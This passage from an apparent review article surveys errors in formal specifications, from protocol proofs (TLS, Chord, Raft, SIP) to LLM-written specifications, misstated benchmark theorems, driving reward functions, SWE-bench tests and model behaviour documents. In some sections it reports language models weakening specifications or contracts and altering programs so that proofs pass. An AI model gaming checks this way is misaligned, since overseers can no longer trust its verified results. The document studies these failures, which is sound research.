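Drucker and Gueron recommended either combining shared keys with server certificates or limiting each key to one client and one server. The second measure would make the assumption in Kobeissi's model true, although he doubts that anyone could enforce it.

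Researchers disagree about how much damage the attack could do. Kobeissi argues that clients almost never have useful exchanges with themselves and that the connection would probably break down at once. This seems right for a browser visiting an online shop. But Drucker and Gueron note that the shared-key option suits networks in which every computer is both client and server. In such a network, computer A might ask computer B to store a backup but receive the confirmation from its own server, so that no other computer holds a copy.

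### Chord's seven invariants

Chord, first presented in 2001, is a method for storing data across many computers without a central server. Each computer has a numerical identifier, and the computers form a ring ordered by identifier. Each one keeps a list of the next few computers in the ring, called its successors. When computers join or fail, the others are supposed to repair the ring.

The original papers on the Chord protocol advertised its "provable correctness", and an accompanying paper listed seven invariants. Zave (2015) reports in *How to Make Chord Correct* that none of the seven always holds, even under the original assumptions. She had found this by modelling the protocol in Alloy, the specification language used in the student exercises, and checking the properties automatically.

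At least four of the invariants are necessary. There must be a ring, there must be only one, its members must be in the right order, and any computer not yet in the ring must be able to reach it. If one of these fails, Chord cannot repair the damage, and some computers are permanently unreachable from others. *Reasoning about identifier spaces* (2016), a later paper on the same problem, concludes that any invariant strong enough for a step-by-step proof must imply all four.

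Suppose computer 10 joins between computers 7 and 19. In the original version of Chord, 10 could begin with 19 as its only successor and fill in the rest of its successor list later. If 19 failed before then, 10 had no working successor and could not reach the ring. In Zave's version, 10 copies 19's list as soon as it joins. Computers also check that a member is working before adding it to their lists, because the original could replace a working successor with a dead one.

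The starting conditions were wrong too. Chord originally started a ring with a single computer, but Zave showed that a ring needs at least r + 1 computers, where r is the length of each computer's list of successors. With lists of three, that means four computers. Her proof assumes that r + 1 computers never leave the ring, although the failures this prevents can happen only in small rings.

In this case, as with the DAI equation, the intended properties were reasonable but the protocol did not satisfy them. The problem was not the attacker model or an overly weak property. The published arguments were informal, and an automatic check of a small model was enough to refute them.

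Some people replied that the flaws were either so obvious that every implementer fixed them or very unlikely to matter. Zave answered that at least some implementers had not found them, and that nobody can estimate how likely they are to matter without knowing the timing of each implementation. Other researchers had also relied on the false claims, including in an analysis of Chord's performance.

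### What Raft's specification leaves out

Raft, the protocol that Verdi uses, keeps copies of data identical across several servers by making each server apply the same commands in the same order. It has a formal specification and a machine-checked proof. In 2026 Lim, a writer at the software-testing company Antithesis, reported that the company had found bugs in every Raft implementation it had tested. In one test, three servers agreed after 243 commands, but then one applied a different 244th command from the other two.

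Lim notes that the formal specification omits some features that real systems need, such as replacing a server and sending a snapshot of the data to a server that has fallen behind. It also does not cover corrupted network packets. The proof therefore gives no guarantees about any of these.

The most serious bug that Antithesis described was in HashiCorp Raft and involved behavior that the protocol does cover. Raft numbers each period of leadership, and the original paper assumes that a server finishes one operation before starting the next. HashiCorp's code handled one kind of message separately, probably to save time. A message announcing a new leader could therefore change the period number while the old leader was still recording a command. The old leader then recorded its command under the new leader's number, and the servers could end up with different commands at the same position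 in their logs.

This is mainly an error in the code, unlike the gaps in the specification. Another of the bugs involved both. The code did not follow the Raft paper's instruction to discard old records after receiving a snapshot, but the formal specification does not describe snapshots, so checking the code against it would not have exposed the mistake. Antithesis sells a testing service and has an interest in showing that proofs are not enough, though it published its test and bug report.

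### Errors found while formalizing internet standards

These well-known failures are a selected sample, like the smart contract cases, so they cannot show how often protocol proofs are wrong. Studies that turn an existing standard into a formal model are less affected by this selection, because they examine protocols that were not already known for a failed proof.

*It Takes a Village* (Basin, Foster and colleagues, 2025) reviews several such studies. The clearest count concerns SIP, a protocol for setting up internet calls. Its main document has 268 pages, and by 2009 its full description filled 142 documents. A team built a simple formal model of SIP and looked for places where a message could arrive unexpectedly, for example because two messages had crossed in transit.

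An official document, many years in preparation, listed seven of these "race conditions" within the scope of the model. The model revealed the same seven and 42 others, so the document had covered 7 of 49, or 14%. This figure describes the completeness of one list, and Basin and colleagues do not report how many of the other 42 caused failures in practice.

The notation may have made the omissions more likely. SIP's documents often illustrated calls with charts in which every message arrived the instant it was sent. Messages cannot cross in such a chart, so an engineer could study it carefully and still miss the problem. The model also showed that two of the earliest extensions to SIP violated basic assumptions of the protocol.

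Engineers sometimes work around an error in a standard before it is officially corrected. The 1981 standard for TCP, which delivers data reliably across the internet, showed one reply to a connection request in a diagram and a different reply in an example. Implementers followed the example, which was right, and an official correction to the diagram appeared in 1989.

For QUIC, a newer protocol that also carries web traffic, researchers wrote formal rules for the packets that each side may send. They then generated random packets that obeyed the rules and sent them to existing implementations. Each failed test had two possible explanations:

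| What happens | If the implementation is right | If the specification is right |
|---|---|---|
| It sends a packet that the rules forbid | The specification is too strong | The implementation is faulty |
| It mishandles a packet that the rules allow | The specification is too weak | The implementation is faulty |

Unlike most mutation testing, this method can expose errors in both the implementation and the standard. The researchers found many errors in implementations and some in drafts of the standard, including one that could let an outsider disrupt a connection. Basin and colleagues give no totals, so an error rate cannot be calculated from the results.

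Another team studied the procedure by which a phone and its home network agree on a key in 5G. They needed several person-months to understand the standard, but much less time to write the model. The most serious flaw they found could cause one customer to be billed for another's use. The standards body fixed all the reported flaws except one, which allows an attacker to violate a user's privacy by replaying old messages.

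Basin and colleagues present these cases as success stories, so this sample is selected too. Specialists did most of the work, often with tools they had developed themselves.

### How protocol analysts respond to the failures

Later models cover many of the attacks that earlier ones missed. In Lowe's model, the intruder can take part as an ordinary user, and the WPA2 model lets an attacker exploit repeated counter values. After finding the Selfie attack, Drucker and Gueron extended an existing model of TLS to include the missing assumption about shared keys.

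Analysts can also examine a protocol before people depend on it. TLS 1.3 went through 28 drafts, and according to Basin and colleagues, an analysis of the 21st found a problem that could weaken authentication in some implementations. That work strongly influenced the final version. Kobeissi suggests that formal analysis may be why attacks on the design of TLS 1.3 had been limited to unusual situations such as Selfie. This is plausible, but the designers also removed many old features that had caused trouble, and nobody can observe how the protocol would have fared without the proofs.

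His other defence is that every study of TLS 1.3 stated which exchanges and attacks it covered, and that none claimed to exclude Selfie. The analysts had concentrated on the kinds of attack that had seriously damaged earlier versions. A clear statement of scope helps readers, but it can include only the limits that the analysts know about. Kobeissi says his model's restriction on shared keys was accidental.

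Researchers also don't always account for known attacks in later models. Drucker and Gueron were surprised that the proofs had missed Selfie, partly because researchers already knew of similar attacks on other protocols, in which a computer receives its own messages back.

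## Specifications written by language models

A language model can write a formal specification from an English description or from existing code. It has to fill in whatever an English description leaves open, and it may copy a bug from existing code into the specification. A model that writes both the code and the specification can also make the proof easier by weakening the specification. Because a proof can succeed even when the specification is wrong, error rates have to be measured against a separate standard, such as human review or an expert's specification of the same code.

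### Errors in 300 reviewed exercises

In *AUXSPEC*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used language models to turn 3,037 programming exercises from the website LeetCode into specifications in Lean. Each specification has a precondition and two versions of the postcondition. The declarative version defines what a correct output is, and may refer to infinitely many objects, so a computer can't always evaluate it. The executable version is a small program that accepts or rejects an output. Tests run only the executable version, so the researchers also tried to prove that the two versions agree on every valid input.

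All 3,037 specifications had passed their tests, and other language models acting as judges had approved them. One of the researchers then compared 300 of them, and the programs written to meet them, with the original exercises, without help from any model. He or she found errors in 21, and an attempt to prove one of the programs correct exposed another, for a total of 22 (7.3%). Ten of the 22 exercises had a fault in the program, which leaves 12 or 13 with a faulty specification, or about 4%. Wang and colleagues also give a tally of specification errors in the same 300 exercises that includes those exposed by trying to prove the two postconditions equivalent:

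| How the error came to light | Errors |
|---|---|
| Review only | 9 |
| Review and proof attempts | 3 |
| Proof attempts only | 2 |
| Total | 14 (4.7% of 300) |

For the nine errors that only the review found, the equivalence proof had succeeded because both versions of the postcondition were wrong in the same way.

One of the two errors that the reviewer missed was a matter of punctuation. The model had written

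∀ i, i < n → A ↔ B,

which looks as if it means that, for every i below n, A holds exactly when B does. Lean groups the symbols differently:

∀ i, ((i < n → A) ↔ B).

When i is n or more, "i < n" is false, so the part in the inner brackets is automatically true and the formula requires B to be true, which no output could satisfy. The other error came from comparing distances with approximate decimal arithmetic, about which Lean can prove very little.

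### How many errors did both checks miss?

A method called capture–recapture gives a rough estimate of how many errors neither check found. Ecologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The calculation below uses counts from Wang and colleagues, who do not make this estimate themselves.

The review caught 12 specification errors, the proof attempts caught 5, and 3 were in both groups. The reviewer therefore caught 3 of the 5 errors that the proof attempts exposed, or 60%. If the reviewer also caught 60% of all the errors, the total is

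12 × 5 / 3 = 20.

Since 14 are known, about 6 would remain undiscovered.

The two checks are not independent, although the method assumes they are. An attempt to prove that two versions of a postcondition are equivalent will fail if they disagree on a valid input, but it can succeed if both contain the same mistake. The proof attempts should therefore have exposed every disagreement and no shared mistakes, so any undiscovered errors are probably shared mistakes. Their number depends on how well the reviewer spotted shared mistakes, which the 60% does not measure.

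| Share of shared mistakes the reviewer caught | Shared mistakes | All errors | Undiscovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 15 | 1 |
| 60% | 15 | 20 | 6 |
| 45% | 20 | 25 | 11 |

The reviewer may catch more than 60% of errors in general, because the two that he or she missed were unusually hard to see. But a reviewer can misread an ambiguous exercise in the same way as the model. The 60% is also very uncertain, since it comes from only five errors.

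### Missing limits on the input

Wang and colleagues used their collection to train two models to write specifications. Two of the researchers then reviewed 100 of the models' specifications that had passed every automatic check. Ten were wrong, all because the precondition omitted a limit on the input, such as a guarantee that the answer fits into 32 bits.

These ten errors are less serious than a weak postcondition, because a proof against such a specification still covers all the inputs it should, along with some that can never occur. But a correct program may fail to verify because of one of those impossible inputs.

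The 10% rate excludes specifications that the automatic checks rejected. The checks accepted 57.7% of first attempts by Claude Opus 5, the best of the general-purpose models tested, and 65.7% of those by the larger of the two trained models. Many rejected attempts probably failed because the model made mistakes in using Lean rather than because it misunderstood the exercise. When the researchers built the collection, misuse of Lean's mathematical library accounted for 29.7% of the rounds of repair, and failed tests for 3.1%.

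### Contracts for C programs

VeriFast is a verifier for C and other languages, particularly suited to programs that rearrange data in memory. It needs a contract (a precondition and a postcondition) for each function, and many hints to guide the proof. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) gave 303 C functions to three models. Each function came with its intended behaviour in English, as a formal contract, or as a formal contract with extra conditions needed for the proof. VeriFast verified 31.4% of the 2,727 results.

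The researchers also compared the contract in each result with the behaviour they had asked for.

| Starting point | Same meaning | Stronger | Weaker | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 649 (71%) | 103 (11%) | 114 (13%) | 43 (5%) |
| Formal contract | 859 (94%) | 25 (3%) | 2 (0.2%) | 23 (3%) |
| Formal contract with extra conditions | 867 (95%) | 18 (2%) | 0 | 24 (3%) |

Across all three rows, 87% of the contracts kept their meaning, but in two of the rows the model only had to leave an existing contract unchanged, so the first row better shows how well these models write a contract from a description. Fan and colleagues count the stronger contracts as successes, although a contract that is stronger than the English description may forbid something the user wanted.

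Two researchers rated each contract separately. They disagreed more than 275 times about the contracts written from English, mostly because the English was ambiguous. That is at least 30% of the 909 contracts, so the 13% in the "weaker" column depends heavily on how the researchers settled their disagreements.

For a sample of 50 functions that the models had found difficult, the researchers repaired every failed result by hand and recorded 1,652 errors.

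| Severity | Errors | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Compile | 383 (23%) | VeriFast cannot read the specification |
| Practical | 1,167 (71%) | The logic is sound, but VeriFast needs another hint |
| Theoretical | 102 (6%) | The specification is logically wrong or insufficient |

Only 22 of the 102 theoretical errors were in contracts and the definitions they use. Most of the others were in proof hints, where a mistake can make a proof fail but cannot change what a successful proof means. Weakened contracts and changes to the program itself are more dangerous. The researchers found changes to the program in 9% of the results, though more than half of those results did not compile.

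The three models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, all now well behind the best. Rates varied a good deal even among these models: Gemini weakened 17 contracts and GPT-4o weakened 56.

### Specifications derived from Move code

*Agentic Specification Generator for Move Programs* (Fu, Xu and Kim, 2025) presents MSG, a tool that writes specifications from code instead of English. Move is the language of the Diem and Aptos smart contracts. MSG asks a language model for each type of clause separately, runs Move's prover, and returns any error messages to the model for another try. With OpenAI's o3-mini, it produced specifications that verified for 300 of 357 functions in Aptos's libraries (84%).

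Experts had already specified many of these functions. They had written 620 clauses for the ones that MSG specified successfully, and MSG's specifications implied 509 (82%). Most of the 111 that it missed were conditions under which a function aborts, often in functions with many layers of calls. But MSG also wrote 291 clauses that the experts' specifications lacked, of which 130 described results, 86 described abort conditions, and 75 listed stored data that a function may change.

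The Move prover accepts partial specifications, and the experts may have left out some clauses on purpose, so this doesn't show that the model specifies code better than they do. More importantly, all 291 clauses are true of the code, but nobody checked whether they describe the behavior Aptos wants. If a similar tool had been run on Balancer's code before the 2025 theft, it could have produced a clause stating, accurately, that the pool rounds the amount down. That clause might have alerted a reader to the problem, but the proof would have succeeded.

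MSG also looks for gaps by deleting random pieces of code and repeating the proof, much as Ji and Xu's FAST does. It reported a gap in 66 of 1,071 runs, and Fu and colleagues conclude that the specifications are comprehensive. That conclusion is too strong, because they used this check only for clauses about results, and most of the clauses that MSG missed were abort conditions.

### Wrongly stated theorems

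In AI mathematics, the formal statement of a theorem serves as a specification. Researchers test a prover by giving it a collection of these statements to prove. A statement that is easier than the original problem gives the prover undeserved credit, and a false one makes the score too low because no prover can prove it.

miniF2F is a widely used collection of 488 problems from mathematics competitions. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, found discrepancies between the English and formal versions of more than half of them and corrected over 300 formal statements. Sixteen problems had been impossible to prove. Many of the other discrepancies were simplifications, such as a formal statement that includes the answer contestants are supposed to find.

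The simplifications raised scores substantially. The researchers had one model translate each English problem into Lean and another prove the result. On half of the original collection, the best pair of models scored 77.5%, but only 49.2% if proofs of greatly simplified problems received no credit. On a corrected version, the two scores were 74.2% and 69.7%.

Some errors come from Lean's conventions. Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers, and division by zero as 0. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a problem about the smallest period of a repeating sequence. The formal version assumed that no number smaller than N was a period. But 0 always counts as a period, because shifting a sequence by 0 leaves it unchanged, so the assumption could never hold and the theorem was vacuous.

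Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five collections and obtained 398 machine-checked certificates of defects. This count is not an error rate, because many of the versions overlap and half of the certificates come from one collection that declares axioms, which a prover could cite. They also chose 20 statements with certified defects and corrected them. Two provers that had solved none of the originals solved three and two of the corrected versions, respectively.

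Experts who write statements by hand also make mistakes. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues spent ten months formalizing the main results of 50 papers from the journal. After the team had reviewed every statement, AI models audited them and found mistakes in 11 (22%). For seven other statements, the audit found that the original paper had left out an assumption. In one of these theorems, a positive number is claimed to be at most a multiple of log ℓ. This is false when ℓ = 1, because log ℓ = 0, so the theorem needs the assumption that ℓ is at least 2.

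Research mathematics is much harder to state than LeetCode exercises, and the models' specifications had already been tested and repaired. The difference between this 22% and the 4.7% for LeetCode exercises is therefore not evidence that models write better specifications than mathematicians.

Browning and colleagues report that Formal Conjectures, a public collection of mostly open problems, had 3,604 statements by October 2026 and had accepted 511 corrections to wrongly formalized ones. That is about 14 corrections per 100 statements, but the share of statements with errors may differ, because one correction can cover several statements, one statement can need several corrections, and some errors presumably remain.

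### Erdős problem 124

Thomas Bloom collects the open problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős on a website. In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved a formal version of problem 124 in Lean. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive, Bloom explained that Erdős had posed two versions of the problem. Aristotle had proved the easier one, which appeared in two collections in 1997. Its proof apparently had no bearing on the harder version, from a 1996 paper.

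Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis, which made the problem follow from a known result. Nobody had noticed this until Aristotle found the proof.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues call this a misformalization, but Bloom thinks the Lean statement correctly formalizes the problem as Erdős wrote it in at least one place. He speculates that Erdős may have meant the harder problem and miswritten it. If so, the error was in Erdős's English text, and comparing the Lean statement with the 1997 text would not have revealed it. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Erdős sometimes stated problems ambiguously and that Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each.

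In other Erdős problems, the formalizer clearly made the error. For example, the Lean version of problem 480 required m to be nonzero when it should have required n to be nonzero. Aristotle exposed that error too.

### Checks on model-written specifications

A common check is the round trip, in which one model translates the formal statement back into English and another compares the result with the original. Ospanov and colleagues tested this on a translation model called Herald, which had up to 128 tries at each problem. The automatic check accepted its translations for 97.5% of the problems, but human experts accepted only 62.7%.

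The number of tries probably explains much of this gap. When Herald had only one try per problem, a model acting as judge accepted 49.6% and people accepted 55.3%, so the judge was slightly stricter than the people. Suppose that a judge wrongly accepts 5% of faulty translations. If it sees 128 of them for one problem, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is

1 − 0.95¹²⁸ ≈ 99.9%.

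A round trip is therefore more useful for checking a finished specification than for choosing among many attempts.

Examples that a computer can run are harder to misjudge. Wang and colleagues tested each specification on correct outputs, which it had to accept, and incorrect ones, which it had to reject. The incorrect outputs matter most for catching weak specifications, because even a postcondition that accepts everything passes the tests on correct outputs. The attempts to prove equivalence still exposed errors in 31 of the 3,037 exercises (1%). In 19 of these, the mistake was in the declarative postcondition, which the tests never ran.

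Trying to prove the negation of a statement that should be true can also expose errors, as small proofs did for QBFT. In 26 of the 31 exercises, the researchers proved that the two postconditions were not equivalent by finding an input on which they disagreed. Browning and colleagues invited their AI auditors to test special cases and to look for a disproof or a suspiciously simple proof. By October 2026, AI systems had proved 40 of the 50 corrected statements, so those 40 are not false. They could still be easier than the theorems in the papers, although nobody had reported another error since their release.

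Models can also check a statement for mistakes by reading it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 this way on 92 labeled problems. It found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were right. The newer models that audited the *Annals* statements found mistakes that a team of specialists had missed, but people still had to check which findings were real.

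## Specifying how an AI system should behave

Developers also write down what they want from AI systems, although the systems' behaviour comes largely from training rather than from code written by people. Researchers have measured errors in reward functions, which score behaviour during training, in the tests used to judge whether a coding agent has succeeded, and in documents that describe how a language model should behave.

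### Reward functions for driving

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and learns to make the total as large as possible. With R for the reward function, and sₜ and aₜ for the state and action at step t of a drive τ, the total is

G(τ) = Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁).

A reward function ranks outcomes instead of dividing them into permitted and forbidden ones, as a postcondition does. A reward function for driving is therefore wrong if it gives a worse drive a higher total reward than a better one.

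Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and examined ten of them closely. They compared the total reward for a car that crashes halfway to its destination with the total for one that never leaves its parking place. They could estimate both totals for nine of the ten papers, and in seven of those the crash earned more reward.

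It is easy to write such a function by accident. Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre on a 100-kilometre trip and loses 10 points for a crash. Crashing halfway earns 50 − 10 = 40 points, and staying parked earns 0. A penalty of 60 points corrects the order, because the crash now earns −10. But a completed trip earns 100, so if p is the probability of completing the trip, driving and staying parked are equally good when

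100p − 10(1 − p) = 0.

This gives p = 1/11. The corrected function would still favour driving a car that crashes on almost ten trips out of eleven, or about once every 60 kilometres. The designer would have to set the penalty at 100,000 points to require at least 100,000 kilometres per crash.

Knox and colleagues made this calculation for the nine reward functions. Even the strictest would have allowed a crash rate about 2,000 times the paper's rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. One of the nine came from a racing game, where road safety is not the right standard.

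Knox and colleagues argue that designers who worry a high penalty will teach the program never to move can start with a low one and raise it during training, provided they keep the true reward function separate from such temporary aids. Of the eight closely examined papers that clearly mixed in hints about how to drive, none described this separation. The published functions were therefore partly specifications and partly teaching aids, so calling some of them "wrong" is slightly harsh.

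Thirteen of the 19 papers gave hints by rewarding behaviour that usually accompanies good driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane. Such hints can discourage safe driving. For example, one paper penalised changing lanes, which gives a car a reason not to move away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

Knox and colleagues also asked how the reward functions were designed. They received answers about eight papers, and in all eight the reward had been adjusted by trial and error until the program drove acceptably. This process removes the faults that show up with one learning algorithm and one length of training, but others may appear when either changes.

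*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) followed this up with an experiment in which practitioners designed reward functions. It reports two ways in which the designs went wrong. A reward function could be overfitted, so that it worked with the algorithm its designer used for tuning but not necessarily with another, or it could be invalid, so that it did not express the task however well the algorithm learned.

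Later researchers have looked for ways to check a reward function before anyone relies on it. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how closely a reward function's ranking of behaviour agrees with a person's. The measure's usefulness depends on the quality of the preferences that the person supplies. A sequel, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), moves from tuning rewards to learning them. In driving research, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that the design stage received too little attention.

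*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) is an older proposal that assumes the written reward will be wrong. It treats a reward function as evidence of what its designer wanted, given the situations the designer had in mind. If a robot meets a type of terrain that was absent from training, the reward is weak evidence about what to do there, so the robot should plan cautiously. The paper's experiments suggest that this can reduce harmful side effects.

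### Tests as specifications for coding agents

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits a software project's files on its own. SWE-bench, the best-known test of such agents, gives the agent a real problem report from a public project, along with the project's code. The agent submits a change, called a patch, and the benchmark runs hidden tests on it. These tests, which mostly come from the project developers' own fix, act as the specification, although they were written to confirm that one particular fix.

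In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept the 500 without major problems as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. At least six engineers examined each task. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 82 tasks (59.4%).

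In 49 of these, the tests are too strong because they enforce details of the developers' solution. One report is a request for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the report, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests check features missing from the description; for example, they check fixes for three problems when the description covers only one.

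The 59.4% applies to tasks chosen because they were hard for a model. If all the other tasks were sound, the rate for the whole collection would be 82 out of 500, or 16%. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, estimated the rate without selecting hard tasks. They asked two language models from different companies whether every reasonable fix by a competent developer would pass the tests, and flagged a task only if both answers were no. On tasks already known to be overly strict or sound, this procedure flagged 89% of the overly strict ones and 4% of the sound ones.

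It flagged 117 of the 500 Verified tasks (23%). One of these requires that a date field stop crashing when someone enters an enormous year, but doesn't specify what the field should return instead. The test accepts only the text "0-0-0". The 30 best agents solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the flagged tests and reran 2,186 patches that had failed. Of these, 61% passed, though some may be wrong patches that the loosened tests no longer catch. When they forced the model to loosen tests in tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed.

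A newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, was no better. OpenAI recommended it as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken. Aggarwal and Hu flagged 35% for strict tests alone. Their figure is higher probably because it includes mild cases and because OpenAI closely reviewed only the 286 tasks that an automatic filter selected.

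### Patches that pass but are wrong

The same tests can also be too weak. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) explains that the benchmark runs only the test files the developers changed for the fix, so a patch can break something else unnoticed. *SWE-ABS* (2026) applies mutation to this problem by generating plausible but wrong patches that pass the existing tests, then writing new tests that reject them. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the strengthened tests rejected 2,184 (20%) of the 11,041 patches that had previously passed.

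Strengthening the tests also made some of them too strict. Before the main evaluation, SWE-ABS inspected all 500 tasks, found that 53 had new tests that depended on details of the developers' patch, and revised or removed those tests.

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter audit. Claude Opus 4.8 passed the tests on 425 of the 500 Verified tasks. For each of those patches, an auditing model looked for a new test that the developers' patch passed and Claude's failed. It found one for 134 patches, or 31.5% of those that had passed. The paper reports the result as 26.8%, which is the share of all 500 tasks.

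This is probably higher than the true error rate. A patch that behaves differently from the developers' patch isn't necessarily wrong, as the date field shows, and the new tests may enforce details that the report left open. The audit can also miss errors, because it compares patches with one reference and searches only some of the inputs.

### Agents that write their own specifications

Ma and colleagues also produced a formal specification for each of the 500 tasks, with code that provably meets it. Language models wrote these, with the developers' patch and the hidden tests in view. Each specification had to reject the original faulty code and most mutants of the corrected code, and other models tried to show that it was too weak or too strong. The researchers then gave Claude different amounts of help:

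| What the agent had | Tasks that passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|
| The report and the code | 85.0% |
| The same, with instructions to write and verify its own specification | 83.8–85.6% |
| The location of the fix | 88.2% |
| A finished formal specification, which also reveals the location | 94.0–96.2% |

Across three verification tools, the agent did not clearly benefit from writing its own specification, but receiving a finished one helped a great deal. Ma and colleagues conclude that producing a correct specification is the bottleneck.

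The finished specifications may also have helped by supplying missing information. Ma and colleagues wanted any verified program to pass the hidden tests, so a specification sometimes had to settle a detail the report left open. They screened the specifications for clues about the fix but relaxed that rule for a few tasks. A specification in structured English raised the pass rate further, to 97.8%, so the formal notation does not explain the improvement on the tests.

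Formality seemed to matter more under stricter checks. About 94% of tasks still counted as solved when the agent had a formal specification and had to verify its code against it, compared with 80.0% when it had the English version. The checks differed, however, because the verified code had to meet the specification, while the other patches had to show no difference from the developers' patch.

In a separate experiment, the agent had to write a specification from the report and the existing code. Three auditing models examined each result, and 56% passed. Averaged over the three tools, the faults were as follows, and one specification could have several:

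| Fault | Share of specifications |
|---|---|
| Leaves out part of the behaviour that the task requires | 42.5% |
| Too strong, so that correct code fails | 13.1% |
| Too weak about a function that it does cover | 3.9% |
| Precondition excludes inputs that the program should handle | 3.1% |
| False or misplaced assumption about existing code | 1.9% |

The models' descriptions of individual functions were good, but often covered too few functions. This problem resembles the gap in Balancer's specification more than the typing errors in Amazon's C library. It also differs from the results for LeetCode exercises, where each task concerns one small program, so there is less to leave out.

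The agent's specifications failed the audit for 92% of the tasks it did not solve and 51% of the tasks it solved. Even when its patch passed the tests, the agent often misdescribed what the patch should do, so the specification alone would be a poor guide to the code.

### Behaviour documents

Companies that train language models also describe in ordinary language how the models should behave. OpenAI publishes its description as the Model Spec. Developers use such documents to decide which responses to reward in training, so a contradiction in the text can make the training inconsistent.

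Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched automatically for contradictions and gaps. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values, such as "task adherence", that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. For each pair, a language model wrote a request that sets the two values against each other, and two more versions in which the user leans towards one of them. In one of these requests, the user has a board meeting in 30 minutes and wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to cloud computing will halve costs.

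This produced more than 410,000 usable scenarios. Twelve models from four companies answered them, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. With r₁, r₂ and so on for the scores that the models' answers received on one value, the disagreement in a scenario x is

D(x) = max(SD of the scores on value 1, SD of the scores on value 2),

where SD is the standard deviation. Zhang and colleagues counted 1.5 or more as high. For two models, that means scores at least 3 points apart, such as 5 and 2. In a subset of 300,000 varied scenarios, more than 70,000 showed substantial disagreement among most of the models.

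Models from different companies may disagree because their makers want different things. To test one document, OpenAI's Model Spec, Zhang and colleagues gave scenarios to five OpenAI models and had three other models judge whether each answer complied with it. Below, an answer counts as flagged if most judges called it non-compliant or unclear. Each row covers a sample of 1,000 scenarios.

| Scenarios | At least one of five answers flagged | All five flagged |
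|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The last column is the most informative about the document. If two principles contradict each other in some scenario, every answer breaks a rule, so the set of permitted answers, A(x), is empty. Zhang and colleagues argue that when five answers differ widely and all fail, the fault is probably in the document, because one of them should have complied if compliance were possible. Their example is a request for information that is useful for research but could also be used to cause harm. Refusing violates the principle "assume best intentions", and providing the information violates the safety principles.

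Five failures do not prove that A(x) is empty, because related models may all miss the same permitted answer. In another scenario, all five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues see a conflict in the document between factual accuracy and a rule to present views from any point on the spectrum of opinion. But they also point out that the document includes a similar case, about a tobacco company, where the model should help. On that reading, the document was clear enough and the training failed.

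The 1.1% figure also doesn't measure how often users run into contradictions, because the researchers wrote every scenario to force a trade-off, and most ordinary requests don't.

The judges were a further source of uncertainty. Pairs of them agreed on 68% to 77% of the answers, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreements they checked to different readings of the document. In one case, parents had asked the model for a home-school science course that left out evolution and climate change. One judge found no false statement in the course, while another considered the omission itself a breach of the rule on factual accuracy. In the scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed most, all five answers were flagged in 9.7% of cases when a majority of judges had to object, and in 49.4% when one objection was enough.

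Some scenarios had the opposite problem. When a user asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all five models declined to explain how to make a gun. Some suggested other ways to stay safe and others offered nothing, yet the judges accepted all the answers. The document does not settle which of these answers a user should get, which is a fault only if OpenAI cares about the difference.

### OpenAI's October 2026 revision

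OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new version drops most of the detailed style guidance and adds a section on using context to work out what people want. Most rules are still defaults that users and developers can change, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026).

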